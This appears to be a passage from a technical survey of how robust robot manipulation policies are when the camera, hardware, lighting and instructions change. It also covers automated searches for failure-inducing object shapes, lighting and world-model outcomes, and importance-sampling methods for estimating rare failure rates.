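Controlled tests of brittleness change one thing about the scene or the robot and keep the rest of the task fixed. In LIBERO, for example, the task may be to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. The test moves the camera 20 degrees around the table but keeps the instruction, the objects' starting positions and the rule for success the same. If the success rate is p₀ before the change and p₁ after it, the loss is p₀ − p₁, and the policy retains p₁/p₀ of its original success rate. Both figures are useful because the same loss can be a different share of the original rate. A loss of 30 percentage points leaves a policy that started at 90% with two thirds of its successes, but leaves one that started at 40% with only a quarter.

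Simulation suits this design because a tester can load identical starting states before and after the change and run thousands of rollouts. Hard tasks then affect both success rates equally, so any difference comes from the change or from chance. But the changed task must still be possible. If the camera turns so far that the bowl is out of view, a failure is weak evidence about the policy.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

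*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to ten VLAs, altering the camera, the arm's starting pose, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the images. Some policies that scored about 95% on the original tasks fell below 30% after modest changes to the camera or the arm's starting pose. The table compares two of the ten policies with ABot-M0, a VLA that *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested on the 10,030 altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus.

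| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60.8% |
| Camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 65.7% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 83.9% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 90.2% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 94.1% |

ABot-M0 completed 80.0% of the altered tasks without extra training on them. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) lists published averages for other recent policies, including 83.9% for VLANeXt and 85.7% for π0.5. VLANeXt's developers chose its design by comparing scores on LIBERO-Plus, so its result may overstate how well it handles other changes.

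Average success rates have risen, but policies are still weakest when the camera or the arm's starting pose changes. On the multi-step tasks of LIBERO-Long, π0.5's success rate fell from 94.6% to 49.2% when Higham and colleagues changed the camera. Ma and colleagues ran each altered task only once, so readers cannot tell from their results which tasks ABot-M0 always fails and which it failed by chance.

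Fei and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA-OFT's high score with reworded instructions came from understanding language. They first gave it no instruction at all. Its success hardly changed on the LIBERO-Object tasks and fell sharply only on the LIBERO-Long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and policies tended to carry out the original task. These policies had apparently learned which movement goes with which scene.

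### A small policy near the top of LIBERO

If a policy can ignore the instruction and still succeed, a high LIBERO score requires less skill than it seems to. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, tested this with a deliberately simple policy. It has 90 million parameters, no language component and no pretraining on large robot datasets, and it receives a code for the task instead of the instruction.

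| LIBERO suite | Small policy | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |

They tuned the small policy separately for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions, which probably inflates its score slightly. It did much worse on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots with more varied scenes, where it scored 60.4% against a best published result of 95.8%. A high LIBERO score alone is therefore poor evidence of general skill, though a generally skilled policy would also score highly.

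Scores near 100% also leave little room to show that one policy is better than another. Jiang and colleagues examined papers that claimed a new best result and found that only 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO were provably significant. The other claims may still be correct, because most papers publish only averages, and the same averages can fit either a significant or an insignificant difference.

Suppose policy A fails 60 of 2,000 rollouts and policy B fails 48 of the same 2,000, so they score 97.0% and 97.6%. If B fails only where A also fails, the two differ on 12 rollouts, all in B's favour, and chance would produce that about once in 4,000 comparisons. If they never fail on the same rollout, they differ on 108 rollouts, split 60 to 48 in B's favour, and chance would produce a split at least that favourable to B more than 10% of the time. Readers could tell which case applies if papers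 published the result of each rollout.

Jiang and colleagues also object that many of LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes lie outside the range of the training data, so a large drop may show that the policy generalises poorly rather than that it fits the benchmark too closely. Their own test stayed inside the training range. It used CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, which gives a policy chains of five instructions and in its standard test always starts the blocks in the same poses. When they drew new poses from the range used in training, the average number of instructions completed by X-VLA, a VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, fell from 4.17 to 3.14. On LIBERO, drawing new starting states by the original procedure changed the success rates of three policies by less than one percentage point each, so LIBERO scores are repeatable within the benchmark's narrow range of scenes.

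### Eleven changes to the robot's hardware

A robot can also differ from the one that recorded the demonstrations. Somebody may bump a camera, bolt the arm to a different table or fit new gripper pads. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, tested eleven such changes at five levels of severity without changing the LIBERO tasks. They ran nine policies, with 500 rollouts per condition and 881,500 in total. They tested eight of the policies under all 210 changed conditions. The pooled results omit the ninth, LingBot-VA, because it has a public version only for LIBERO-Long.

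Pooled over all changes, the success rate fell from 93.2% without a change to 91.4% at level 1, 84.5% at level 2, 76.7% at level 3, 59.1% at level 4 and 50.9% at level 5. At level 3, the success rate ranged from 44.8% to 93.1%, depending on the change.

| Change | Setting at level 3 | Pooled success |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera in a new place | 20° around the workspace, 1.2 times nearer or farther | 44.8% |
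| Scene camera twisted in place | 10° | 59.6% |
| Robot base moved | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% |
| Movements executed in a rotated direction | 10° | 75.2% |
| Different camera lens | field of view 8° wider or narrower | 77.7% |
| Different control rate | 50 commands per second, not 20 | 78.6% |
| Table raised or lowered | 4 cm | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera shifted | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0% |
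| Movements too strong or too weak | 20% | 90.8% |
| Noise in the arm position reported to the policy | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1% |

Rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and each suite has only ten tasks. Cui and colleagues therefore resampled whole tasks to compute their confidence intervals. The 95% interval for pooled success at level 3 runs from 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide as it would be if all 168,000 rollouts were independent.

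They also checked whether the changed tasks were still possible. In 5.0% of the rollouts with a changed camera, an object needed for the task was essentially never visible, mostly at the higher levels. These rollouts count as ordinary failures, which slightly exaggerates the damage from moving the camera, but they explain little of the largest drops. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 95% to 23% at level 4 of the camera move, even though every object it needed remained visible.

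### How the ranking changes

The next table lists each policy's success rate with no change, its mean success rate across the eleven changes, and its success rate under the change that lowered it most. The last two figures are averages over all five levels of severity.

| Policy | No change | Mean over changes | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 71.0% | 29.5% (camera position) |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 80.8% | 41.9% (control rate) |
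| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 79.6% | 60.8% (robot base) |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 84.6% | 67.4% (wrist camera) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 76.1% | 58.9% (robot base) |
| π0 | 91.9% | 75.2% | 57.5% (camera position) |
| MolmoAct | 84.5% | 59.5% | 21.5% (camera position) |
| NORA | 83.8% | 55.0% | 11.6% (camera position) |
| LingBot-VA (LIBERO-Long only) | 95.0% | 69.7% | 31.8% (control rate) |

Of the eight fully tested policies, X-VLA ranks first without a change and sixth under its worst change. Cosmos Policy drops from second to fifth, while π0.5 rises from fourth to first. Without a change, the top five are within one percentage point of each other, or 20 rollouts in 2,000, so their order means little. The gaps in the last column are far larger. Most entries in that column are based on 10,000 rollouts, so the tendency of an observed minimum to be too low has little effect here.

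X-VLA also ranks sixth by its mean over the changes, so the mean already shows most of its fall. The worst change adds more information about Cosmos Policy, which ranks second by the mean. Cosmos Policy succeeds at least 73.8% of the time under ten of the changes, but only 41.9% of the time when the control rate changes. At a site where the control rate never varies, a tester could leave out that change, and Cosmos Policy would then have the highest worst-case success rate of all eight policies.

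Averaging over severity levels also hides where performance collapses, which is more useful to an engineer than the average. With the wrist camera shifted, π0.5 succeeds 95%, 94%, 91%, 37% and 19% of the time at levels 1 to 5. Its average of 67.4% is not close to the rate at any level, and the collapse comes somewhere between a shift of 4° and 10 mm and one of 8° and 20 mm. If each of the 210 combinations of change, level and suite counts as its own condition, π0.5 succeeds 8.4% of the time in its worst condition. That is still the highest worst-condition rate of the eight policies, since each of the others succeeds at most 1.2% of the time in its worst condition.

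Choosing between two policies also requires knowing roughly how often each change occurs. When the scene camera moves by 20 degrees, X-VLA succeeds 18% of the time and π0.5 74%. Even by average success, π0.5 would be the better choice if the camera were moved this far in more than about 1.2% of rollouts and nothing else changed. But if the camera never moves and the directions of the arm's movements drift instead, X-VLA does much better, succeeding 96.8% of the time over the five levels compared with 75.1% for π0.5.

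### Faults that leave the images unchanged

That drift is a calibration fault. The system's estimate of the angle between the camera and the arm is wrong, so every movement goes slightly to one side. The fault does not change the first image, so the policy can detect it only from where the arm ends up.

Further training on altered images made a policy more successful under two changes to the scene camera, but made little difference under changes that did not involve that camera. The comparison is fairly clean because OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but received further training on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Cui and colleagues found that this training raised success from 59.0% to 78.7% when the scene camera was in a new place and from 70.1% to 86.7% when it was twisted. With the calibration fault, OFT-Plus scored 66.3% and OpenVLA-OFT 67.3%. The two were within two percentage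 points of each other on every change that did not involve the scene camera.

One of those changes, shifting the wrist camera, does alter the images. The LIBERO-Plus training had varied only the scene camera, and OFT-Plus scored 72.3% with a shifted wrist camera, compared with 73.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. The extra training protected against the kinds of change it included and, as far as these tests show, no others. OFT-Plus would have appeared robust in a test that changed only the scene camera.

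X-VLA's resistance to the calibration fault may come from the form of its commands. Most of the other policies specify a small movement from the current position, so errors in direction can add up. X-VLA specifies the position the hand should reach, and the arm can keep correcting until it gets there. X-VLA also differs from the others in its training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

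Lowering the control rate to 5 commands per second did more damage than any other change. The policies had learned from demonstrations at 20 commands per second, and at the lower rate their pooled success fell to 15.3%. Cui and colleagues had predicted a mild effect. They traced part of the problem to overshooting. In the rollout they examined, at 20 commands per second, the arm completed about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrived, so a policy learns to request much larger movements than it needs. At 5 commands per second, the arm completed about 64% and went too far.

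OpenVLA-OFT also plans eight commands each time it processes new images, so at the lower rate it acts on old images for 1.6 seconds instead of 0.4. Under these conditions, its success rate fell to 10% of its unperturbed level. Allowing four times as long for the task raised this to 21%, but the more effective remedy was to supply new images every 0.4 seconds, which raised it to 80%.

A high score under one change can also mean that the policy does not use the affected sensor. Shifting the wrist camera does not change NORA's success rate, because NORA never receives that camera's images.

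### Blur, noise and misleading instructions

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered more of the path from sensor to motor. It tested seven policies under 22 perturbations, each at three levels, using 40 LIBERO tasks and five random seeds, for 93,800 rollouts in total. Ten of the perturbations affect the images, four the instruction, three the reported state of the arm, three its movements and two the objects in the scene. Success rates fell from 79–97% without perturbations to 40–63% with them.

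The policies GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA each scored 95.0% on the unperturbed tasks. Over all perturbations, they scored 57.4% and 49.7%, a gap of 7.7 percentage points. The tie is approximate because each unperturbed score comes from only 200 rollouts, compared with 13,200 for each perturbed score.

Individual perturbations separated the policies much more sharply. When Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA retained less than 2% of their original success rate, while the other five policies retained 60% to 73%. OpenVLA-OFT's failure is surprising because Fei and colleagues had found that it could do some tasks with no instruction. The text evidently affects its movements, even though it often fails to follow the instruction.

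Motion blur produced a different pattern. As the blur grew from mild to strong, π0.5 retained 67% of its success rate, then 36%, then 0.5%, while TBD-VLA retained about 68% at every level. TBD-VLA's loss may come partly from the test procedure, because it was already large under mild blur and did not grow with stronger blur. Running the perturbation software at zero strength would help to check this.

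LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG give conflicting results on noise in the reported position of the robot's hand. Chen and colleagues found it to be the second most harmful of the 22 perturbations, and no policy retained more than 51% of its success. Cui and colleagues found almost no effect on the pooled score at level 3. At their strongest level, with position noise of 50 mm, π0.5 succeeded 96.8% of the time. Both studies tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, and their ranges of position noise overlap.

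The effect of noise may depend on where it enters. When Cui and colleagues fed 20 mm of noise to both the policy and the controller that moves the arm, OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Spatial fell to 47%. But Chen and colleagues describe adding noise only to the policy's input, so where the noise enters does not explain the disagreement. Until someone runs both versions of the test on the same policy with the same software, neither result is a reliable guide to how a robot with a faulty position sensor would behave.

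### Changes in the middle of a task

In these tests, the new camera position or lighting is usually in place before the robot starts to move, but in practice somebody may bump the camera while the arm is reaching for an object. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) compares three runs that are identical until a given instruction begins. The scene then stays the same in the first run, changes immediately in the second, and changes while the robot is moving in the third. The main results cover 1,526 cases for each of ten policies.

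A change in mid-movement reduced success on the affected instruction by an average of 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the policy. These averages understate the effect of a change when it happens, because they count cases that never received the change as showing no loss. Only 45% to 81% of a policy's cases received it. In the rest, the robot had already failed or the change was not feasible.

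Timing mattered for changes in what the robot sees, such as image noise or a shifted camera. These changes lowered success rates by 5.4 points less when they began mid-movement than when they were present from the start. X-VLA, for instance, completed 82.8% of instructions without a change, 49.4% when the camera was shifted from the start, and 63.8% when it shifted mid-movement. Returning the arm to its starting position while leaving the scene changed removed the benefit. This suggests that policies do better with later changes because the arm has already covered part of the distance. For physical changes, such as moving the target object or pushing the arm, Pakdamansavoji found no clear effect of timing.

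So tests that alter the camera before the start probably exaggerate the immediate harm from a bump in the middle of a task. But tests with a single task don't measure harm that comes later. Among cases where a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next instruction if the change had been made. The scene stayed altered, and the drop was about the same whether the change came before or during the earlier movement.

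CALVIN-MAX also includes runs in which the software goes through the whole procedure but changes nothing. Of 293 such runs, 290 matched the original run's result on every instruction, so the procedure itself causes very few failures.

### Rougher movement in successful rollouts

A policy may also complete a changed task but perform it less well. In one rollout that Higham and colleagues describe, π0.5 drops a bowl, picks it up again and puts it on the plate, which counts as a success. To measure such differences, they compared successful rollouts from LIBERO with those from LIBERO-Plus. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks with a changed camera, π0.5 and VLANeXt had almost the same success rate but moved very differently.

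| Measure with a changed camera | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Increase in duration | 22.5% | 4.2% |
| Increase in total gripper movement | 37.8% | 2.5% |
| Increase in average jerk | 24.1% | 3.2% |
| Increase in 95th percentile of jerk | 48.7% | 12.8% |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high jerk means abrupt movements that can wear out the arm. For π0.5, the 95th percentile of jerk within a rollout, a tail metric, rose twice as much as the average.

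Across 63 combinations of policy, suite and change, larger losses of success tended to come with longer and jerkier successful rollouts, but the correlations were moderate, between 0.40 and 0.56 for the measures of duration, jerk and gripper movement. Success rates alone would therefore miss much of the deterioration. The comparison leaves out failed rollouts, which may contain the worst movements, and this can make a change look beneficial. For example, with altered lighting on LIBERO-Goal, gripper movement varied less between successful rollouts than before. Higham and colleagues suggest that the policies may have lost the ability to recover from a bad grasp, so only the clean attempts still succeeded.

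### Severity, combined faults and realism

The test designers chose the severity levels themselves. Cui and colleagues do not claim that even their mildest levels match drift measured on real robots. A level 3 camera shift is also not comparable with a level 3 change in gripper pads, so the finding that camera position is the most harmful change applies only to the sizes they tested.

The ranking also depends on the level. When the eight policies are ranked by success under each one's worst change, OFT-Plus is second at level 3, with 58%, and fifth at level 5, with 13%. But at level 5, only about four percentage points separate second place from fifth. π0.5 is first at both levels, so its lead is more convincing than the order below it. A fixed list of settings can also miss worse ones between or beyond those tested, which a search tailored to each policy might find.

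Changing one factor at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to identify, but real faults often occur together. Suppose a policy retains 90% of its success rate with a moved camera and 90% with worn gripper pads. If the two effects were independent, it would retain 81% with both. But if the policy normally uses the camera to make up for poor grip, the combined loss could be much larger, and testing each change separately would not show this.

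In *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) simulated faults inside the arm's joints, most of them in combination. Their seven scenarios include a heavy load, rising temperature and worn gears, modeled as friction, slack in the gears, flexible joints and poor compensation for gravity. Without faults, π0.5 succeeded 97.0% of the time on LIBERO. Its success rate averaged 49.1% over the seven scenarios and was 29.5% in the worst, where gears and bearings had worn in every joint.

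These figures do not show that combined faults are worse than single ones. When Lee and colleagues tested each of the four effects alone on π0, its success rate ranged from 21.1% to 74.1%, compared with 23.0% to 75.5% in the seven scenarios. Severity and timing differ between the tests, so measuring the effect of combining faults would require running the same faults at the same strength, separately and together.

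The same study gives further reason to doubt that robustness training carries over to new kinds of fault. Training with random noise in the policy's movements raised π0.5's average over the seven scenarios from 49.1% to 51.0%, and training against deliberately harmful disturbances raised it to 49.8%. The same methods lowered π0's average from 41.7% to 39.8% and 38.8%, respectively.

A simulated fault may also behave differently from a real one. Lee and colleagues had a physical arm repeat a recorded task three times while carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights, and adjusted their simulated load to match how far the arm strayed from its normal path. The adjusted simulation reproduced the increase in error after the arm picked up the bowl and matched the real arm better than random noise did. This is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because they fitted it to the same movements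 they compared it with. No policy was reacting to what it saw during the recorded task, so the match in the arm's path doesn't show whether the simulated success rates are right.

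## Automated searches for failure and estimates of how often it occurs

Automated red-teaming searches for conditions that make a policy fail. It uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose which settings to try next, so it can find failing conditions that are missing from a benchmark's fixed list. A successful search proves that a failing condition exists, but to estimate how often the robot will fail in use, a tester also needs to know how often such conditions occur there.

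The rate at which a search produces failures can differ greatly from the rate in ordinary runs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested software that drives commercial trucks. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of a truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 ordinary runs, the truck never hit the other vehicle. They then trained two search methods to choose the noise, using 1,000 runs for each. In 300 further runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision 94.6% of the time, and diffusion-based failure sampling did so 3.1% of the time.

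Neither figure is a collision rate for ordinary driving. Under the noise that Warner and colleagues assumed, the 2,000 ordinary runs are consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.15%, at 95% confidence. Adaptive stress testing caused so many collisions because it used extremely unlikely noise. Its noise sequences had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for diffusion-based sampling. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer collisions, but they are more relevant because they needed noise about as likely as that in the ordinary runs. Warner and colleagues class four of these nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could.

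### Object shapes that make a policy fail

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for object shapes that make a policy fail. They start from a computer model of an object the policy handles well, such as a USB plug.

1. Choose some points on the object's surface to move and others to hold fixed. A person can do this, or a vision-language model can pick from numbered points shown in four views of the object. The model ranks its suggestions by whether similar objects exist and whether the change is likely to trouble the policy.
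2. Shift the movable points by small random amounts. A solver bends the rest of the surface smoothly to follow them, while the fixed points stay in place.
3. Run the unchanged policy on the new shape in simulation, from many starting poses, and record its success rate.
4. Keep the shapes with the lowest success rates, copy them, shift a random half of the movable points in each copy, and return to step 3.

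The search uses only the score for each shape, so it works on any policy that can run in the simulator. Goel and colleagues tried ten shapes per round for ten rounds. With 64 grasps per shape, a search on one object takes 6,400 simulated grasps.

They applied it to Contact-GraspNet, a grasp-planning network, on 22 household objects. The worst shape for each object lowered the success rate by an average of 76% relative to the original object. Picking the lowest of 100 scores exaggerates the drop somewhat. If every shape had a true success rate of 80%, the lowest of 100 scores from 64 grasps each would average about 67%. Chance can therefore explain a relative drop of about 17%, far less than 76%.

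The trials on physical arms avoided this bias because they took place after the search had selected the shapes. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed four of the shapes and ran 40 trials per plug and 20 per household object.

| Object | Original shape | Shape from the search | Same shape after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| USB plug, second shape | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
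| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | not tested |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | not tested |

The simulator's predictions for the two plugs, 25% and 45%, were both close. With 40 trials, the 95% interval is 11% to 38% for a rate of 22.5% and 76% to 97% for a rate of 90%, so the drop on the first plug is much too large to be chance.

Goel and colleagues retrained one copy of the policy on each new plug together with the original, entirely in simulation. The two copies still inserted the original plug in 85% and 95% of physical trials. The policy can evidently learn to insert a shape it used to fail on. Finding out whether the retrained policy has new weak points would take another search.

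### Searches over objects, lighting and images

The same approach works for other parts of a scene. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searched for the worst rotation of an object, the worst position, size and brightness of a light, and the worst place on the table for an everyday image such as a barcode. The search tried ten settings in each of 50 rounds. It scored settings higher if they changed the policy's movements, and much higher if they made the task fail. The table shows failure rates, averaged over four LIBERO suites, for unchanged scenes, random changes and the changes the search found.

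| Policy | No change | Object rotation: random, searched | Lighting: random, searched | Image on table: random, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56%, 83% | 38%, 63% | 33%, 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42%, 68% | 26%, 48% | 21%, 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5%, 88% | 12.5%, 34.5% | 14.3%, 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35%, 86% | 5%, 12% | 12%, 46% |

On the LIBERO-Long tasks, OpenVLA failed 98% of the time with the worst rotations, 89% with the worst lighting and 90% with the worst image placement. The search for the worst changes accounts for only part of these failure rates, because OpenVLA also failed 46% of the time with no change and 52% to 77% of the time with random changes.

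The range of conditions that cause failure can be narrow. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time when Liu and colleagues drew rotations from the distribution found by the search. When they widened that distribution tenfold, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations. A robot that handles objects in random orientations would therefore rarely encounter the worst ones. But if a machine upstream always places objects in the same way, the robot could encounter a bad orientation on every pick.

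### Forecasting failures from edited photographs

A simulator for a new workplace can take months to build. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for one by editing photographs from the robot's cameras. An image model adds a rubbish bin or turns the table blue, for example, and a vision-language model discards edits that do not match the request. The method produces 100 edited images for each condition and compares the policy's internal representations of these images with those of training images.

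The method flags an edited image as abnormal if its representation is too far from those of its nearest training images. The threshold depends on the policy's usual success rate, so for a policy that normally succeeds 65% of the time, it flags about 35% of normal images. The forecast failure rate for a condition is the share of its edited images that the method flags.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts for two grasping policies under twelve conditions, in more than 500 physical trials. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method forecast both results correctly. Across the twelve conditions, the forecasts differed from the observed success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Even a perfect forecast would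 miss by up to about 9 points on average, because each observed rate comes from only about 20 trials. The 10-point error is therefore close to what chance alone would produce, and the 19-point error is about twice that.

The forecasts were good enough to guide training. For one policy, Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts: blue lighting, a blue table and a different table height. Retraining raised success in those conditions two- to sevenfold. Success also rose two- to fivefold with other lighting and table colours, for which they had collected no new data. These untrained conditions were also changes of colour, so the result is consistent with the earlier LIBERO-RIG results, where training on one kind of change did not protect against others.

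Majumdar and colleagues chose the twelve conditions themselves, so the method ranks a list of suspected problems and does not search for new ones. It also misses anything a camera cannot see, such as when an object looks the same but is heavier. Because it uses only the first image of each rollout, it cannot detect problems that begin later.

### Steering a world model toward bad outcomes

A world model is a learned model that predicts what a robot's sensors would show after given actions. Many world models generate video from random noise, and different noise can produce different futures for the same actions. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from a height, some generated videos may show a spill and others may not. A tester who generates only one or two videos could easily miss the spill.

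*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for noise that makes a video model generate a specified bad outcome. A vision-language model scores how well the generated video matches a description such as "the coffee beans spill", and the method adjusts the noise to raise that score. A second score penalises noise that no longer resembles ordinary random noise, because such noise tends to produce impossible videos.

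On 100 recorded failures from six manipulation tasks, the world model reproduced 54% without steering and 94% with it. A model that always predicted failure would score 100% on this test, so Seo and colleagues also tested cases where the bad outcome should not occur. Steering did not make beans spill from a closed bag. In a simple simulated driving task where they knew every possible outcome, steering found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms, but removing the penalty on unusual noise produced many false alarms.

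They also used the method to improve π0.5, retraining it with a tenth of the usual weight on successful demonstrations that turned into failures under steering. The retrained policy succeeded in 71% of rollouts, compared with 39% for the original.

Steering can produce only outcomes that the world model has learned to generate. When Seo and colleagues tried to steer a driving model that had not been trained on collisions, it produced hardly any collisions. The same search on a version trained with collision videos produced many. A search may therefore find no failures because the world model's training data lacked them, even if the policy is unsafe.

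### Whether a long enough search breaks anything

A search with no limits could make any policy fail, for instance by enlarging a plug until it no longer fits the socket. A failure found by search is informative only if the altered task is still possible, the failure also happens outside the simulator, and the tester reports how much searching it took to find it.

Goel and colleagues limit the change in shape by capping the average distance that the movable points travel. If a proposed shape exceeds the cap, they scale down all its movements. The searches still found large drops, but the cap reduced the relative drop from 76% to 58% for grasping, from 74% to 61% for the plug, and from 99% to 45% for a drawer-opening policy. A cap in millimetres keeps the shape close to the original, but the resulting plug may not match any that is manufactured.

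Retraining offers a better check on whether the task is possible. The retrained policy inserted the first printed plug in 90% of trials, so the plug does fit, and the original failures came from the policy. The evidence for Eva-VLA's rotations is weaker. Liu and colleagues let objects take any orientation, to cover cases such as a cup that has fallen over, and some of these orientations may make the task impossible for any policy. Retraining π0.5 on the conditions from the search lowered its failure rate under the worst rotations from 86% to 57%, so at least some of the original failures were avoidable. The remaining failures could be a mixture of brittleness and impossible tasks.

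The four printed shapes show that failures found in simulation can carry over to hardware. But the shapes are all rigid and cover only two kinds of task, and Goel and colleagues warn against assuming that failures will carry over for every task and object.

The most useful way to judge how much effort it takes to find failures is to compare a search with random changes. In the grasping study, random shifts of the same points produced a relative drop of 65%, compared with 76% for the full search. Most of the drop therefore came from trying many shapes, and a fairly simple search would have found it. The search mattered much more for Eva-VLA's rotations, where π0.5 failed 35% of the time under random changes and 86% under searched ones.

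A search with a fixed budget can separate robust policies from brittle ones. With the same number of attempts, the lighting search raised π0.5's failure rate from 4% to only 12%, but OpenVLA's from 23.5% to 63%, which shows that a long search does not break every policy.

The number of random attempts also roughly indicates how large a failing region is, just as a run of rollouts with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If 500 random attempts find nothing, failures probably cover less than 0.6% of the settings. A guided search that finds nothing gives no such limit, because its attempts are not independent draws.

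*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives results that allow this calculation. It describes a search for starting conditions that cause a world model to make large prediction errors in a block-pushing task. Each run tried 64 conditions from a list of 12,016 valid ones. Random search found an error above the paper's threshold in 10.9% of runs, and the paper's own method did so in 54.7%. The random search result implies that only about 0.2% of the conditions on the list, or roughly 22, produce errors above the threshold.

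Shi and colleagues then retested the worst conditions with new random seeds and tested neighbouring conditions. Errors near the worst conditions remained high, at about twice the level near other conditions, which rules out a single unlucky run as the explanation. As the researchers write, "Validity does not imply prevalence," and these tests do not show how often a robot would meet such conditions.

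### Estimating a rare failure rate

Suppose a battery lies partly hidden under a towel in 0.2% of a warehouse robot's picks. The policy fails on half of these picks and never fails otherwise, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who runs 1,000 randomly sampled picks has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

Importance sampling corrects for testing such cases more often than they occur by giving each result the weight

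w = (probability of the condition in use) / (probability of the condition in the test).

Suppose the tester draws half of the 1,000 picks from the hidden-battery cases and half from ordinary operation. Ordinary operation also contains a few hidden batteries, so these make up 50.1% of the test. About 250 picks fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.002/0.501, or about 0.004, and the estimated failure rate is

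250 × 0.004 / 1,000 = 0.1%.

The estimate has a standard error of about 0.005 percentage points. With 1,000 ordinary picks, the standard error would be 0.1 points, as large as the failure rate. Ordinary testing would need about 334,000 picks to reach the same precision.

The correction depends on the 0.2%, which has to come from records of the site because the test contains no information about it. If batteries were hidden under towels in 1% of picks, the true failure rate would be 0.5%, but the tester would still report 0.1% because the test would look the same.

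The method can also miss failures outside the hidden-battery cases. Suppose the policy fails 0.1% of all other picks too, which doubles its true failure rate to 0.2%. The test includes only about 499 of these other picks, and there is a 61% chance that none of them fails. If none does, the estimate stays near 0.1% and its small standard error is misleading.

### An upper bound that allows for missed failures

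Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that accounts for this danger. They estimate how often a more realistic simulation fails from a set of starting conditions that a simplified model labels as safe.

One method first looks for the region where failures occur. It runs most of its tests near the apparent border between success and failure, which it locates using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates both the outcome and the uncertainty of that estimate. The rest of the tests are random, in case there are failures elsewhere. The method then draws a simple geometric shape around the failures and samples from it.

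A share m of the final tests comes from this region and the rest from ordinary operation. The ordinary tests prevent any weight from exceeding 1/(1 − m). In the battery example, m is one half, so no weight can exceed 2. If q̂ is the weighted failure rate in n tests and V is the sample variance of the weighted results, the true failure rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

q̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)(1 − m)).

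The second term reflects the spread of the results and becomes small when the tests concentrate on the right region. The third term allows for rare, heavily weighted failures that the tests missed. It shrinks as 1/n, whereas the margin in ordinary testing shrinks as 1/√n.

The next table applies the formula to the battery example at 95% confidence and compares it with the usual binomial bound for ordinary tests. Both columns assume that each test produces the expected number of failures.

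| Number of tests | Bound from ordinary tests | Bound from weighted tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.47% | 1.84% |
| 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.28% |
| 100,000 | 0.118% | 0.119% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.105% | 0.102% |

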